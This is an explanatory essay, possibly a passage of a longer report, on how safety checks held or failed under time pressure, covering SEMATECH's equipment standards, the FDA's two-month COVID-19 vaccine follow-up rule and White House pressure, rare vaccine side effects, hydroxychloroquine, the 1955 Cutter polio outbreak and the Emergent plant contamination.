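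The best-known safety standard of this kind is SEMI S2, a guideline for the design of chipmaking equipment. SEMI, the suppliers' trade association, published the first version in the early 1990s. It covers dangers such as chemical leaks, electric shock and moving parts. The guideline is voluntary, but a chipmaker can make it binding by including it in a purchase contract. SEMATECH wrote that it had helped draft uniform safety guidelines for equipment suppliers and get the industry to adopt them, but it did not name S2. ITRS's *Environment, Safety, and Health* (2001), part of the industry's international technology plan, listed conformance to S2 among the requirements for new equipment.

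A design standard can protect people even when nobody knows which chemical is harmful, because a well-sealed machine with good exhaust reduces exposure to all the vapors inside it. Companies outside the consortium could also buy improved machines sooner after 1991, when SEMATECH stopped requiring suppliers to reserve new equipment for members for a year.

But a standard for new machines does little to protect people who work with old ones. Its effect also depends on the companies that make and buy the equipment, since they write it and decide whether to require it.

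### The health studies SEMATECH left to others

SEMATECH's final report describes no health study of its own. Digital, IBM and the trade association commissioned the miscarriage studies. SEMATECH seems to have been well suited to long-term health research, because its members employed many of the country's chip workers and had already agreed to share information about their factories.

There were some reasonable grounds for this. SEMATECH was a manufacturing research organization, and about 60 percent of its technical staff were on loan from members, usually for two years, while a study of cancer has to follow people for decades. Members may also have feared that the results would help workers sue them. But the trade association showed that rival companies could take part in a joint study, so the obstacles could be overcome.

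Cancer research took much longer. In 2001 a scientific committee appointed by the trade association found no positive evidence that chip fabrication increased the risk of cancer, but too little evidence to rule it out. The committee wanted the association to plan a full study immediately, but the association first checked whether one was feasible. It eventually financed a study, published in 2010, that followed about 100,000 workers and found no increase in cancer deaths. This is reassuring, although many of the workers were still fairly young.

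The International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative, SEMATECH's manufacturing arm, presents the industry's overall safety record as excellent in its *Overview of the Semiconductor Industry and Its Approach to Chemical Management* (2006), citing low injury and illness rates, enclosed machines and safety measures that often exceed legal requirements. The *Overview* states that workers in modern plants are not exposed to chemical hazards under normal conditions, but acknowledges that maintenance staff may have to bypass the usual protections. Critics reply that cleanrooms recirculate air and that their filters remove dust but not solvent vapor. The industry's injury figures are probably sound, but they would not reveal a higher miscarriage rate, just as wartime shipyard statistics missed asbestos disease.

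### How much speed pressure was there?

SEMATECH's members felt some urgency. They founded it during what *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) calls a "perceived crisis," and gave themselves five years to regain the lead in manufacturing. Senior executives tracked milestones closely, and in 1991 the consortium removed a layer of management so that projects would finish on time. In its 2006 overview, SEMATECH's manufacturing arm estimated that a chipmaker could lose 2 million euros in profit for each day a new chip was late. The 2001 technology plan called for faster ways to assess new chemicals that would protect health "without delaying process implementation."

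But SEMATECH never had to decide whether to ship a dangerous product that soldiers or patients urgently needed. It had no emergency powers, and a late project mainly cost its members money. None of the official reports describes a safety objection that halted or delayed a SEMATECH project. Its internal safety checks are therefore untested, and its history offers little evidence of whether an inspector could have stopped work despite a deadline.

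SEMATECH is useful evidence of how a consortium chooses its goals. The member companies controlled the board and first pursued the goals they had joined for. SEMATECH created a formal chemical safety program after outsiders persuaded Congress to ask for one, and Congress had influence because it supplied half the money.

That influence did not last. In July 1994 the board voted to continue without federal funding, and Congress made its last appropriation in fiscal year 1996. GAO's audits also ended. SEMATECH's manufacturing arm later opened a center for environment, safety and health. In announcing it, the arm promised lower energy use and costs and higher productivity, but no research on workers' health, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Sematech tackles green issues*.

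## What did regulators refuse to shorten during Operation Warp Speed?

In 2020 the FDA repeatedly had to choose between a deadline and a safety objection, which SEMATECH never had to do. The agency had let vaccine companies overlap stages of testing, but it would not authorize a vaccine until a large placebo-controlled trial had shown that it worked and researchers had followed the typical volunteer for two months after the last dose. White House officials resisted the two-month wait, which made authorization unlikely before the presidential election on 3 November.

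### The evidence rules

By law, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorization if it is reasonable to believe that a product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. FDA officials wanted stronger evidence for vaccines because millions of healthy people would receive them.

The FDA's first rules, issued as guidance in June 2020, required a vaccine to prevent at least 50 percent of cases in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 percent. *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, includes the guidance in full.

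Efficacy is 1 minus the illness rate in the vaccinated group divided by the rate in the placebo group. Suppose the groups are the same size, with 10 cases among the vaccinated and 20 in the placebo group. The estimated efficacy is 1 − 10/20, or 50 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −7 to 77 percent, so the vaccine might do nothing. With 60 and 120 cases, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to about 32 to 63 percent, and the vaccine passes. A vaccine barely effective enough to pass therefore needed a trial with at least 150 cases, while a very effective one could pass with far fewer.

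Pfizer's vaccine easily met the FDA's 50 percent minimum. Of the first 170 cases in its main trial, only 8 were in the vaccinated group, an efficacy of about 95 percent. The minimum would have mattered more for a less effective vaccine. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* noted that naming a figure appeared to set a precedent, but the FDA later dropped the fixed number.

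The June guidance did not specify how long companies had to follow volunteers before seeking an emergency authorization. The FDA set that period in October, in *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). It asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose, so at least half the participants had to have reached two months. It also asked for well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for at least one month, and evidence from at least three production lots at each factory.

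The placebo group also usually had to include at least five severe cases of COVID-19. The FDA wanted to rule out a vaccine that made later infections worse, as a vaccine for another respiratory virus had done in the 1960s. Such a vaccine would lead to more severe cases in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group, but no one could detect that difference until enough people had fallen seriously ill.

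Neither set of guidance was legally binding. A company could apply with less evidence, but it would risk a public refusal.

### Why two months?

Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center that regulates vaccines, feared reactions such as transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, the paralyzing illness that had ended the swine flu program in 1976 (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*). Marks said these tend to appear within about six weeks to two months of vaccination. Slaoui, the scientific head of Warp Speed, cited an FDA analysis showing that 90 percent of vaccine reactions occur within the first 42 days, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Two-Month Safety Window For COVID Vaccines Based On Adverse Events*.

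Two months of follow-up gave doctors time to notice and investigate an illness that began in the sixth week. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020) also gave a reason unrelated to side effects. The first wave of antibodies peaks within two to four weeks, so a trial that stopped then could make a vaccine look more effective than it was. If protection faded quickly, signs of this might appear in the second month.

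Krause and Gruber, senior vaccine reviewers at the FDA, admitted that two months was a compromise. A license normally requires at least six months of safety data, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing. The six-week pattern also came from older vaccines, and some of the new ones relied on methods that no licensed vaccine had used. Waiting longer would have been easier to defend scientifically but harder to justify while thousands of people were dying each week.

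### How the two-month rule survived

The fullest account of the dispute comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which published its findings in August 2022. Democrats led the panel, as PBS NewsHour's *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment* (2022) pointed out, and its language about the Trump administration was hostile. But its account of the vaccine rule relies largely on an interview with Stephen Hahn, whom Trump had appointed as FDA commissioner, and on messages officials sent at the time.

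Hahn said that the FDA chose the two-month period in the summer of 2020 and told vaccine companies about it informally while they were designing their large trials. The companies therefore knew the standard before the White House objected to it.

On 8 September, the chief executives of nine competing vaccine companies issued a joint pledge, according to Merck's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020). They promised to apply only after a phase 3 trial that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective, according to the text in Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge*. The pledge does not mention two months, so it did not settle the dispute, but it made asking for an exception embarrassing for any company.

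The companies had legal protection against most injury claims, so concern for their reputations probably motivated them more than fear of lawsuits. People would not take a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed, and a failure could damage trust in a company's other products.

From mid-September, Hahn had several meetings and calls with Alex Azar, the health secretary, and Azar's aides, who questioned the timeline and the scientific basis for the guidance. FDA staff hoped to publish the guidance on 23 September. That day, Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, reportedly told Hahn that the White House would not approve it because it would delay a vaccine. That evening, President Donald Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it.

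Hahn refused to change the text, arguing that journalists would report any change and that public confidence would fall further. The guidance was still held up on 29 September, when Marks complained to Hahn that the uncertainty was causing more problems than a decision either way would.

The FDA then found another way to publish the standard. It had to prepare a briefing paper for a public meeting of its vaccine advisory committee on 22 October, and staff added an appendix summarizing the advice they had already given companies, including the two-month rule. Hahn told the White House beforehand but did not ask permission, and the agency posted the paper on 6 October. Later that day Meadows called to say the guidance was approved, and the FDA issued it within hours of the briefing paper, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020).

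GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) reports that two administration officials denied anyone had blocked the guidance and said it had simply gone through review. Their denial is hard to reconcile with a text message Hahn's chief of staff sent that day about "the guidance we couldn't get out."

Once the briefing paper was public, blocking the guidance no longer served much purpose. Anyone could read what the FDA had told the companies, and an authorization based on less evidence would have looked like a political decision.

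The two-month follow-up rule pushed authorization past the election. Pfizer began its large trial in late July and had enrolled about 30,000 people by the third week of September, according to TribLive. Volunteers received a second dose several weeks after the first, so the typical volunteer could not have reached two months of follow-up until well into November. Pfizer applied on 20 November.

The FDA had also promised to hold a public meeting of its advisers before authorizing any vaccine, and to publish the evidence at least two business days before the meeting. The advisers discussed Pfizer's vaccine on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention. That evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to authorize it. The next day, according to press reports, Meadows demanded Hahn's resignation if the authorization did not come by nightfall. Hahn recalled only an unclear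 remark that might have been about his job. The FDA issued the authorization that day. The threat may have brought the announcement forward, but it came too late to affect the review of the evidence.

### Who could see the trial results early?

In a blinded trial, neither the volunteers nor the company running it knows who has received the vaccine, so someone else has to check whether illnesses are more common among vaccinated people. Joffe, Babiker and colleagues, in *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, describe the board that did this for the government-funded trials. Its eleven members came from four countries, had no financial ties to the vaccine companies, and could receive $200 a meeting. Pfizer's trial had its own board.

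Outside statisticians showed the board the results for each group. The board could also learn whether a particular sick volunteer had received the vaccine. Because it oversaw several trials of 30,000 to 40,000 people each, it could check whether a problem with one vaccine also appeared with another.

The board had no formal authority to stop a trial. For each trial, it advised a group that included the company and two federal agencies, one of which had appointed the board. Companies still followed its requests to recruit more people from the groups the pandemic had hit hardest, even when this meant pausing enrollment of others. Some companies had planned to check continuously for signs of efficacy after only a few cases. The board recommended that all the companies wait for agreed numbers of cases, so that every vaccine would face a similar standard.

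Joffe and colleagues, who were members and staff of the board, wrote that nobody had interfered with its work. They had an interest in saying so, but the board was also willing to embarrass a company. In March 2021 it objected that AstraZeneca's announced results might be out of date, and the company lowered its efficacy figure from 79 to 76 percent.

### Two trials stop before the election

AstraZeneca paused its trials worldwide on 6 September 2020, after a vaccinated volunteer in Britain reportedly developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, one of the reactions on Marks's list. Zimmer, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported that an earlier neurological illness had also halted the trials until an independent board judged the illness unrelated to the vaccine.

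*AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine is back on track after getting the green light* (Baker, 2020) reports that the British trial resumed within a week on the recommendation of the country's regulator. The FDA did not let the American trial restart until 23 October, 47 days after the pause began (University of Oxford, *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume*, 2020). The FDA eventually reached the same conclusion as the British regulator, so the extra caution may have gained little. The delay was easier to accept because the US government was backing several other vaccines. If AstraZeneca's had been the only candidate, the FDA would have been under much more pressure to let the trial resume.

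Johnson & Johnson (2020) announced on 12 October that it had paused its trials because of an unexplained illness. Eleven days later the company was preparing to resume. It had found no clear cause and no evidence that the vaccine was responsible, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Johnson & Johnson readies to resume COVID-19 vaccine trial in the US* (2020).

Joffe and colleagues later revealed that this vaccine's trial was paused after a vaccinated volunteer developed a blood clot in a vein draining the brain. The volunteer also had a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The board agreed that the trial could continue, and no other participant had the same illness. One case was not enough to show whether the vaccine had caused it.

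### What a trial of 40,000 people can miss

Looking for a rare side effect is like sampling shells for a rare defect. The side effect must occur in about 3 of every n people to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once among n vaccinated people.

One case is rarely convincing, however, because people also fall ill for other reasons. Suppose the illness is so rare that researchers expect no cases in the placebo group. If the vaccine is harmless, each case is equally likely to occur in either group, so the chance that six cases all occur in the same group is 2 × 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 3 percent. Six cases among vaccinated people and none in the placebo group would therefore be reasonably strong evidence. The table shows how common a side effect must be for a trial to have a good chance of finding one case or six.

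| People vaccinated in the trial | 95 percent chance of at least one case | 80 percent chance of at least six cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 2,500 |

These figures assume that researchers follow everyone long enough for a reaction to appear. With a median follow-up of two months, only about half of 15,000 vaccinated people have reached two months. For a reaction that takes that long to appear, the first figure in the table becomes 1 in 2,500.

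The FDA knew that the trials would miss rare reactions. It therefore required companies to plan how to monitor people vaccinated under an emergency authorization, and asked them to keep their placebo groups going for as long as feasible.

### The clots and the heart inflammation

The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in late February 2021. On 13 April, the agency and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use because six women, out of about 6.8 million people who had received the vaccine, had developed clots with low platelet counts. The pause gave officials time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make this illness worse.

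Use of the vaccine resumed ten days later. By then officials had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million recipients, or roughly 1 in 530,000. The trial had about 45,000 participants, according to Johnson & Johnson, and half of them received the vaccine. At the reported rate, the trial had about a 4 percent chance of including a case. It did include one, but nobody could recognize the pattern until millions of people had received the vaccine. In May 2022, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take a different one.

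Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was more common but affected a narrower group. In spring 2021, doctors in Israel and the US military noticed cases in young men who had received the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. Reports to the American monitoring system later suggested about one case for every 10,000 to 20,000 second doses among males aged 12 to 24. Most patients recovered quickly. The FDA added a warning in June 2021.

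Pfizer's trial in 12- to 15-year-olds vaccinated only about 1,100 children, roughly half of them boys. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a group of 550 boys would have about a 5 percent chance of including one case.

Both reactions usually appeared within two weeks of a dose, so the FDA was right about timing. Waiting four months instead of two would probably not have revealed either, because the trials had too few people. Surveillance after authorization found both, and it worked because doctors reported what they saw and officials were willing to pause a vaccine they had recently declared safe.

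### Hydroxychloroquine

Earlier in 2020, the FDA had authorized a treatment on much weaker evidence. On 28 March, it allowed doctors to give two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, to certain patients hospitalized with COVID-19. The agency relied on small studies, according to Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022), when many researchers hoped existing drugs would work. One widely publicized French study had 36 patients.

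Trump had already called the drug a possible "game changer" and urged its immediate use. Azar had told Hahn to look at it after a television host discussed it. On the morning of the authorization, the White House coronavirus coordinator forwarded Hahn an email from another television host promoting the French study. The FDA certainly knew what the president wanted, but none of this proves that pressure caused the decision. The subcommittee's main findings on the drug concern what happened afterwards.

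By 24 April 2020 the FDA was warning that hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine could cause dangerous heart rhythms. It revoked their emergency authorization for COVID-19 on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it, because the drugs were unlikely to work. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, then pressed FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to reverse the decision. Steven Hatfill, a volunteer adviser who worked with Navarro, drafted a new application and arranged for a Detroit hospital system to submit it, to hide the White House's role. The FDA rejected it in August.

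The same commissioner had approved the drug in March and refused it in August, when the pressure was at least as strong. By August the FDA had results from larger studies to cite. In March it had almost no evidence, but that was enough for approval under the "may be effective" standard. It had published no minimum standard for COVID-19 treatments and did not take the decision to a public meeting of advisers. The patients were seriously ill and had no proven treatment, so taking a chance on a familiar drug was more reasonable than it would have been for healthy people.

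Later that August, on the day before the Republican convention, the FDA authorized plasma from recovered patients. Health officials had asked for better data, and Trump had accused the agency of stalling. At a press conference, Hahn said that plasma would save 35 of every 100 sick patients. In fact, the death rate was 35 percent lower in one group of patients who received plasma rich in antibodies than in similar patients who received weaker plasma. If 10 in 100 patients would otherwise die, a 35 percent reduction saves three or four of them. Hahn apologized the next day. The mistake gave people another reason to doubt the FDA just before the argument over vaccines, and may have made Hahn less willing to give way again.

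### Antibody tests without review

In March 2020, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, before it had reviewed them. Companies had to check the accuracy of their own tests, notify the agency, and state on the label that the FDA had not reviewed them. By the end of April, more than 100 were on sale, and many were inaccurate.

Even a fairly good test can mislead people when few of them have had the disease. Suppose 5 percent of people have been infected, and a test is right 95 percent of the time for both infected and uninfected people. Among 10,000 people, it correctly identifies 475 of the 500 who were infected, but it also gives a positive result to 475 of the 9,500 who were not, so half of the people who think they may be immune because they tested positive were never infected.

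On 4 May the FDA reversed the policy, giving companies ten business days to apply for authorization and setting minimum accuracy levels. Two senior officials later conceded that the original policy was flawed.

In this case, the pressure on the FDA came mainly from critics who had just blamed it for delaying tests for the virus itself, rather than from the White House. Officials did not want to repeat that mistake. They also considered antibody tests less risky because doctors were not supposed to use them alone to diagnose an infection. But many people wanted to know whether they were immune, and the FDA had left the companies to judge their own products.

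### Did waiting cost lives?

Factories were making vaccine before authorization, so every week of waiting left usable doses in storage. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, but waited another 11 days to have enough safety data to apply. The FDA's review, including the public meeting, took three more weeks. Britain authorized the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States.

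Suppose a shorter follow-up rule had protected 5 million Americans one month sooner. That number is generous, given how few doses the companies had delivered by the end of the year. At the pandemic's first-year average of about 37,000 deaths a month, COVID-19 killed roughly 1 in 9,000 Americans each month. If the first 5 million recipients were mostly old and had ten times the average risk, about 5,600 of them would have died in that month without a vaccine. A vaccine that prevented 90 percent of those deaths would have saved about 5,000 lives. Deaths that winter ran at more than twice the first-year average, so the number saved could be above 10,000. If the doses had gone to health workers at average risk, it would be closer to 1,000.

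Krause and Gruber argued that a shorter wait "could destroy the scientific credibility" of any authorization. Lost credibility could also have led to deaths by reducing vaccination. The United States had about 258 million adults, so a fall of one percentage point in vaccination would leave about 2.6 million more of them unvaccinated. The virus killed roughly 1 in 570 adults in its first year. At that rate, and with the same 90 percent protection from the vaccine, the fall would cause about 4,000 more deaths over the following year. A fall of one or two percentage points would therefore cancel most or all of the gain from authorizing a vaccine a month sooner.

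A loss of that size was plausible. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of adults who said they would probably or definitely get a vaccine fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, then rose to 60 percent in November. The two-month rule cannot account for all of that rise, because by then the election was over and the first trial results were excellent. Nobody knows how many people would have refused a vaccine the FDA had authorized in October under White House pressure.

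A narrower authorization might have avoided some of this conflict. For people at ten times the average risk, the chance of dying of COVID-19 in a single month was about 1 in 900, and it was far higher in some nursing homes. That was a greater danger than almost any side effect that a trial with 15,000 vaccinated people could have missed after one month. The FDA could have authorized the vaccine for the oldest people in mid-November and waited for the full two months of data before authorizing it for everyone else. But it would have had to explain why the vaccine was safe enough for nursing home residents but not yet for the staff, only weeks after the president accused it of playing politics.

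## Why did vaccine factories fail in 1955 and 2021?

A clinical trial tests only the doses that volunteers receive, so it cannot show whether a factory will make later doses the same way. In April 1955 the federal government licensed a polio vaccine that had just succeeded in the largest clinical trial ever held, but some of the vaccine that one company shipped contained live polio virus, which paralyzed children. In early 2021 a factory in Baltimore contaminated one COVID-19 vaccine with an ingredient of another, though no contaminated doses are known to have reached anyone.

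### Killing a virus with formaldehyde

Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by growing poliovirus in monkey kidney tissue, filtering it, and then killing it with formaldehyde. Killed virus cannot infect anyone, but the immune system still learns to recognize it. Too little formaldehyde treatment leaves some virus alive, and too much makes the vaccine useless.

During the treatment, technicians took small samples, diluted them, and added them to living tissue to see how much virus could still grow. Cornfield, Halperin and Moore explain in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* how Salk used these measurements. On a logarithmic scale, the measurements seemed to fall in a straight line, which would mean the same fraction of the virus died each hour. Salk extended the line to predict when the vaccine would be safe.

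If half a cubic centimeter (cc) contains a million infectious doses at the start and only one after two and a half days, the amount of live virus is falling by a factor of about 250 a day. If that rate holds until the sixth day, one infectious dose will remain in 125 million cc. A child received 1 cc at a time, so the margin would be very large. Salk wrote that treating the virus for three times as long as it took to reach the first low point "guarantees absolute safety."

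The later part of the line was hard to check because by the third day live virus was too rare to appear in such small samples. The prediction also assumed that formaldehyde reached every virus particle equally well. If scraps of kidney tissue shielded one particle in 100 million, the early measurements would look almost the same, but the decline would stop at about one infectious dose in every 50 cc, however long the treatment continued. About one injection in 50 would contain live virus.

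Cornfield and colleagues, statisticians at the National Institutes of Health, looked at 104 batches from one manufacturer. Twelve still contained live virus when the treatment should have been complete. The statisticians fitted curves to those twelve and to 17 of the good batches, and 26 of the 29 curves bent away from the straight line predicted by Salk's method, so the virus was dying more slowly than expected. The curves for the bad batches looked no different from the others. The early measurements therefore could not identify a dangerous batch, and safety depended on testing the vaccine after treatment.

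Those tests were also weak. If one cc in 5,000 contains a live particle, a test of 500 cc has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, and the test could also miss live virus that was in the sample. The average lot in April 1955 held about 260,000 cc, so at that rate of contamination around 50 injections from it would contain live virus. Most of the children who received them would probably have stayed well, since polio infection seldom causes paralysis. The companies also injected vaccine into monkeys, but that test was less sensitive than tissue culture.

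### What changed between the trial and the license

Officials knew before the 1954 trial that companies were having trouble making the vaccine. Two of the first six lots tested by the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control failed, and the manufacturers' own tests rejected two more, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). The laboratory's chief, William Workman, recommended postponing the trial. *Polio, Politics, Publicity, and Duplicity* (Brandt, 1978) recounts his warning that an occasional lot might pass the tests and still contain live virus.

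The government had no legal power to stop the trial, but the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which was paying for it, delayed the start by four weeks and accepted strict conditions. The manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's and the government's would all test the vaccine. A company also had to make eleven consecutive safe lots before anyone could use any of them.

The consecutive-lot requirement was valuable because one test can easily miss a trace of live virus, but a long run of results provides good evidence about the factory. Cornfield and colleagues later worked out a version of the rule in which inspectors test 4,500 cc from every lot, and 20 clean lots in a row give about 99 percent confidence that no more than 5 in every 100,000 cc released contain live virus.

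Even during the trial, the organizers did not apply this principle consistently. They used two lots that a company had made between lots that tested positive. Experts later reexamined the slides and concluded that all four lots had been clean, so the children came to no harm, but nobody knew that at the time of the injections.

The government dropped both conditions when it licensed the vaccine. A company now had to submit samples and a protocol (a detailed record of how it had made and tested a lot) only for lots it wanted to sell. Federal scientists approved most lots by reading the protocols. They finished their own tissue tests on about half the lots and monkey tests on only six. The checks were much less extensive than in 1954, though Brandt goes too far in writing that the laboratory never used its right to make spot checks.

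Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, had found live virus in 9 of its 27 lots and thrown them away. No rule required the company to tell the government, and it didn't. If a third of lots fail at random, the chance that a given eleven in a row will all pass is about 1 percent ((2/3)<sup>11</sup>), and the chance of such a run anywhere among 27 lots is about 7 percent. The old requirement of eleven consecutive passing lots would therefore probably have kept Cutter's vaccine off the market.

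The trial provided no evidence that Cutter's vaccine was safe, because the organizers had used vaccine only from Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. On 12 April 1955 Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan announced that the vaccine worked. Consultants met the same day and unanimously recommended licensing it, and the health secretary, Oveta Culp Hobby, signed licenses for six manufacturers. By the next day the laboratory had released 13 lots, four of them from Cutter.

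Companies had been sending in samples and protocols since January, so the review was less hasty than it looks. Another week of reading would not have revealed the lots Cutter had discarded, because the protocols did not include them.

### Bernice Eddy's monkeys

Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had already seen evidence of the problem. She tested six samples of Cutter's vaccine between August and November 1954, and three of the samples paralyzed monkeys. The Washington Post's *The tainted polio vaccine that sickened and fatally paralyzed children in 1955* (2020), which relies largely on the vaccine researcher Paul Offit, reports that Eddy told Workman about the results and that he never told the committee that recommended the licenses.

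It is not clear why. By April the laboratory had fully tested six newer lots from several companies and found no live virus, which may have made Eddy's results seem out of date. But Workman had predicted this kind of failure a year earlier. The Public Health Service's August 1955 calendar of events does not mention Eddy's results.

In a confidential memo that May, Victor Haas, who ran the institute that included the laboratory, argued that more government testing would not have prevented the accident. He thought manufacturers should be responsible for safety, and that constant government testing would make them feel less responsible. The laboratory also had a staff of only 35.

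Later tests suggest Haas was wrong about prevention. After the recall, several laboratories examined 16 of Cutter's 17 lots, using less than 6 liters of vaccine in tissue culture and about 570 monkeys. They found live virus in all six lots that investigators had linked to excess polio cases, and in two others. The laboratories had given some of the monkeys cortisone to make them more sensitive, so routine testing might not have caught all six lots, but it would very likely have caught some.

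### The outbreak and the recall

On 25 April 1955 the Public Health Service learned that a child in Chicago had become paralyzed about a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. Reports of five cases in California followed the next day. On 27 April Surgeon General Leonard Scheele asked Cutter to recall everything it had shipped. According to Brandt, Scheele had no power to order a recall, but Cutter agreed and alerted all its distributors within an hour. By then about 400,000 people had received its vaccine.

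Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted the cases that the government's new surveillance unit had accepted by late October:

| People with polio linked to Cutter's vaccine | Cases | Paralyzed | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 79 | 61 | 5 |
| Their families | 105 | 80 | 4 |
| Others in the community | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| Total | 204 | 158 | 11 |

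More than half of the people who fell ill had never received the vaccine but had caught the virus from someone who had, often a child with no more than a mild illness. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963), a later and fuller report, attributed more than 250 cases to Cutter's vaccine.

The evidence against the vaccine was strong. In two thirds of the vaccinated people who were paralyzed, paralysis began in the injected limb, as it usually did in monkeys injected with live virus. Idaho, which rarely had polio in spring, reported 61 of the cases. Two lots used there led to about 152 cases per 100,000 injections, counting cases among relatives and neighbors, while no other lot in the school program led to more than 15.

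Cutter was not the only company with a problem. Investigators suspected one lot from Wyeth Laboratories after polio cases in Maryland and Pennsylvania, although repeated tests never found live virus in it. When the manufacturers opened their full records in May, officials learned that live virus had often survived the planned treatment. According to *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Offit's book on the subject, the manufacturers did not completely understand the process.

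### Cutter's defense and the new rules

In August the Public Health Service reported that it could not determine exactly why live virus had survived, and admitted "fundamental weaknesses" in its own safety tests. Cutter's publicists prepared a statement calling the report a complete vindication, according to Time. Scheele replied that the report was neither favorable nor unfavorable, but said there was no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners. A jury later found that the company was not negligent.

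Cutter followed the rules and threw away every lot in which it found live virus. But it knew that a third of its lots had failed, and it neither warned the government nor asked Salk for help. It should have recognized that such a high failure rate was alarming, even without a regulation.

Scheele suspended all polio vaccination on 7 May, after more than four million injections. The government then required larger samples, a longer series of tests, and a final test after bottling, in case virus had got in late. It also made the minimum requirements, previously only guides, binding. A new Division of Biologics Standards, with about four times the staff of the laboratory it replaced, assigned a scientist to each of the six manufacturers' plants. An expert committee approved every lot, considering both the lot's test results and the factory's record of consecutive successes. By the end of 1955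 companies had released another 37.5 million cc without any known cases of polio from the vaccine.

These checks slowed the program. The government released 10.5 million cc of vaccine in the two weeks after licensing, much of it stockpiled beforehand, but only about 1.8 million cc in the six weeks after it tightened the rules. By late August, 6.5 million children had been vaccinated, instead of the planned 20 million.

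The delay may have done more harm than the contaminated vaccine. In upstate New York that year, about 21 of every 100,000 unvaccinated children aged 6 to 10 developed paralytic polio, compared with 4 of every 100,000 vaccinated ones. If the same difference applied to the 13.5 million children who missed their injections, about 2,300 more of them were paralyzed than if they had been vaccinated. That estimate is probably too high, because companies might not have made enough vaccine anyway and some of it would have arrived late in the polio season. But even a tenth of that number would exceed the 158 people paralyzed in the Cutter outbreak. Keeping the 1954 conditions in April would have caused some delay, but much less than stopping the whole program in May did.

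### Two vaccines in one Baltimore plant

In 2020 the federal government relied on Emergent BioSolutions to make COVID-19 vaccine at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) said the company won the contract despite a history of serious deficiencies. Audits in 2020, some by the company's vaccine customers, found weaknesses in how the plant prevented contamination. The committee's investigators reported that senior executives had heard warnings about their quality systems for years (Associated Press, 2022). *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds* (Bruggeman and Pezenik, 2022) reports that some executives had also raised concerns in private.

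Emergent made the main ingredients of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines in the same plant. Each vaccine uses a modified virus, grown in tanks of living cells, to carry genetic instructions into human cells. If a little of one virus gets into a tank meant for the other, it can multiply there. Keeping the two viruses apart requires separate equipment, careful cleaning and well-trained staff, but the investigators found that Emergent had inexperienced workers and high turnover.

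In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson's testing showed that a batch of its vaccine, enough for up to 15 million doses, contained the AstraZeneca ingredient. FDA inspectors had visited Emergent's plant about six weeks earlier. FDAnews' *Emergent Hid Quality Problems With COVID-19 Vaccines, New Report Shows* reports that shortly before the visit, employees removed quality-control tags from Johnson & Johnson batches. Emergent did not tell the inspectors about its quality problems, according to Medical Xpress' *Company hid problems with COVID vaccines from FDA* (2022).

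The FDA shut the plant in April, and the government moved AstraZeneca's production elsewhere. By the time the contamination became public, Emergent had discarded material for about 240 million doses, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*. The House report of May 2022 put the total at nearly 400 million. The company and federal officials had previously disclosed only 85 million. Most of the discarded material was bulk ingredient rather than vaccine in vials.

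Emergent replied that it had cooperated fully with the government and its customers and that the figure of 400 million was inaccurate, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*. The count depends on how many doses a tank of ingredient would have yielded, but a different yield could hardly reduce it to 85 million. Democrats led the investigation and had a political interest in criticizing a Trump administration contract, but Emergent's general claim of cooperation does not explain the missing tags. Associated Press' *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker* reports that the company had received $330 million by the time the government ended the contract in 2021.

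### Which barriers made the difference?

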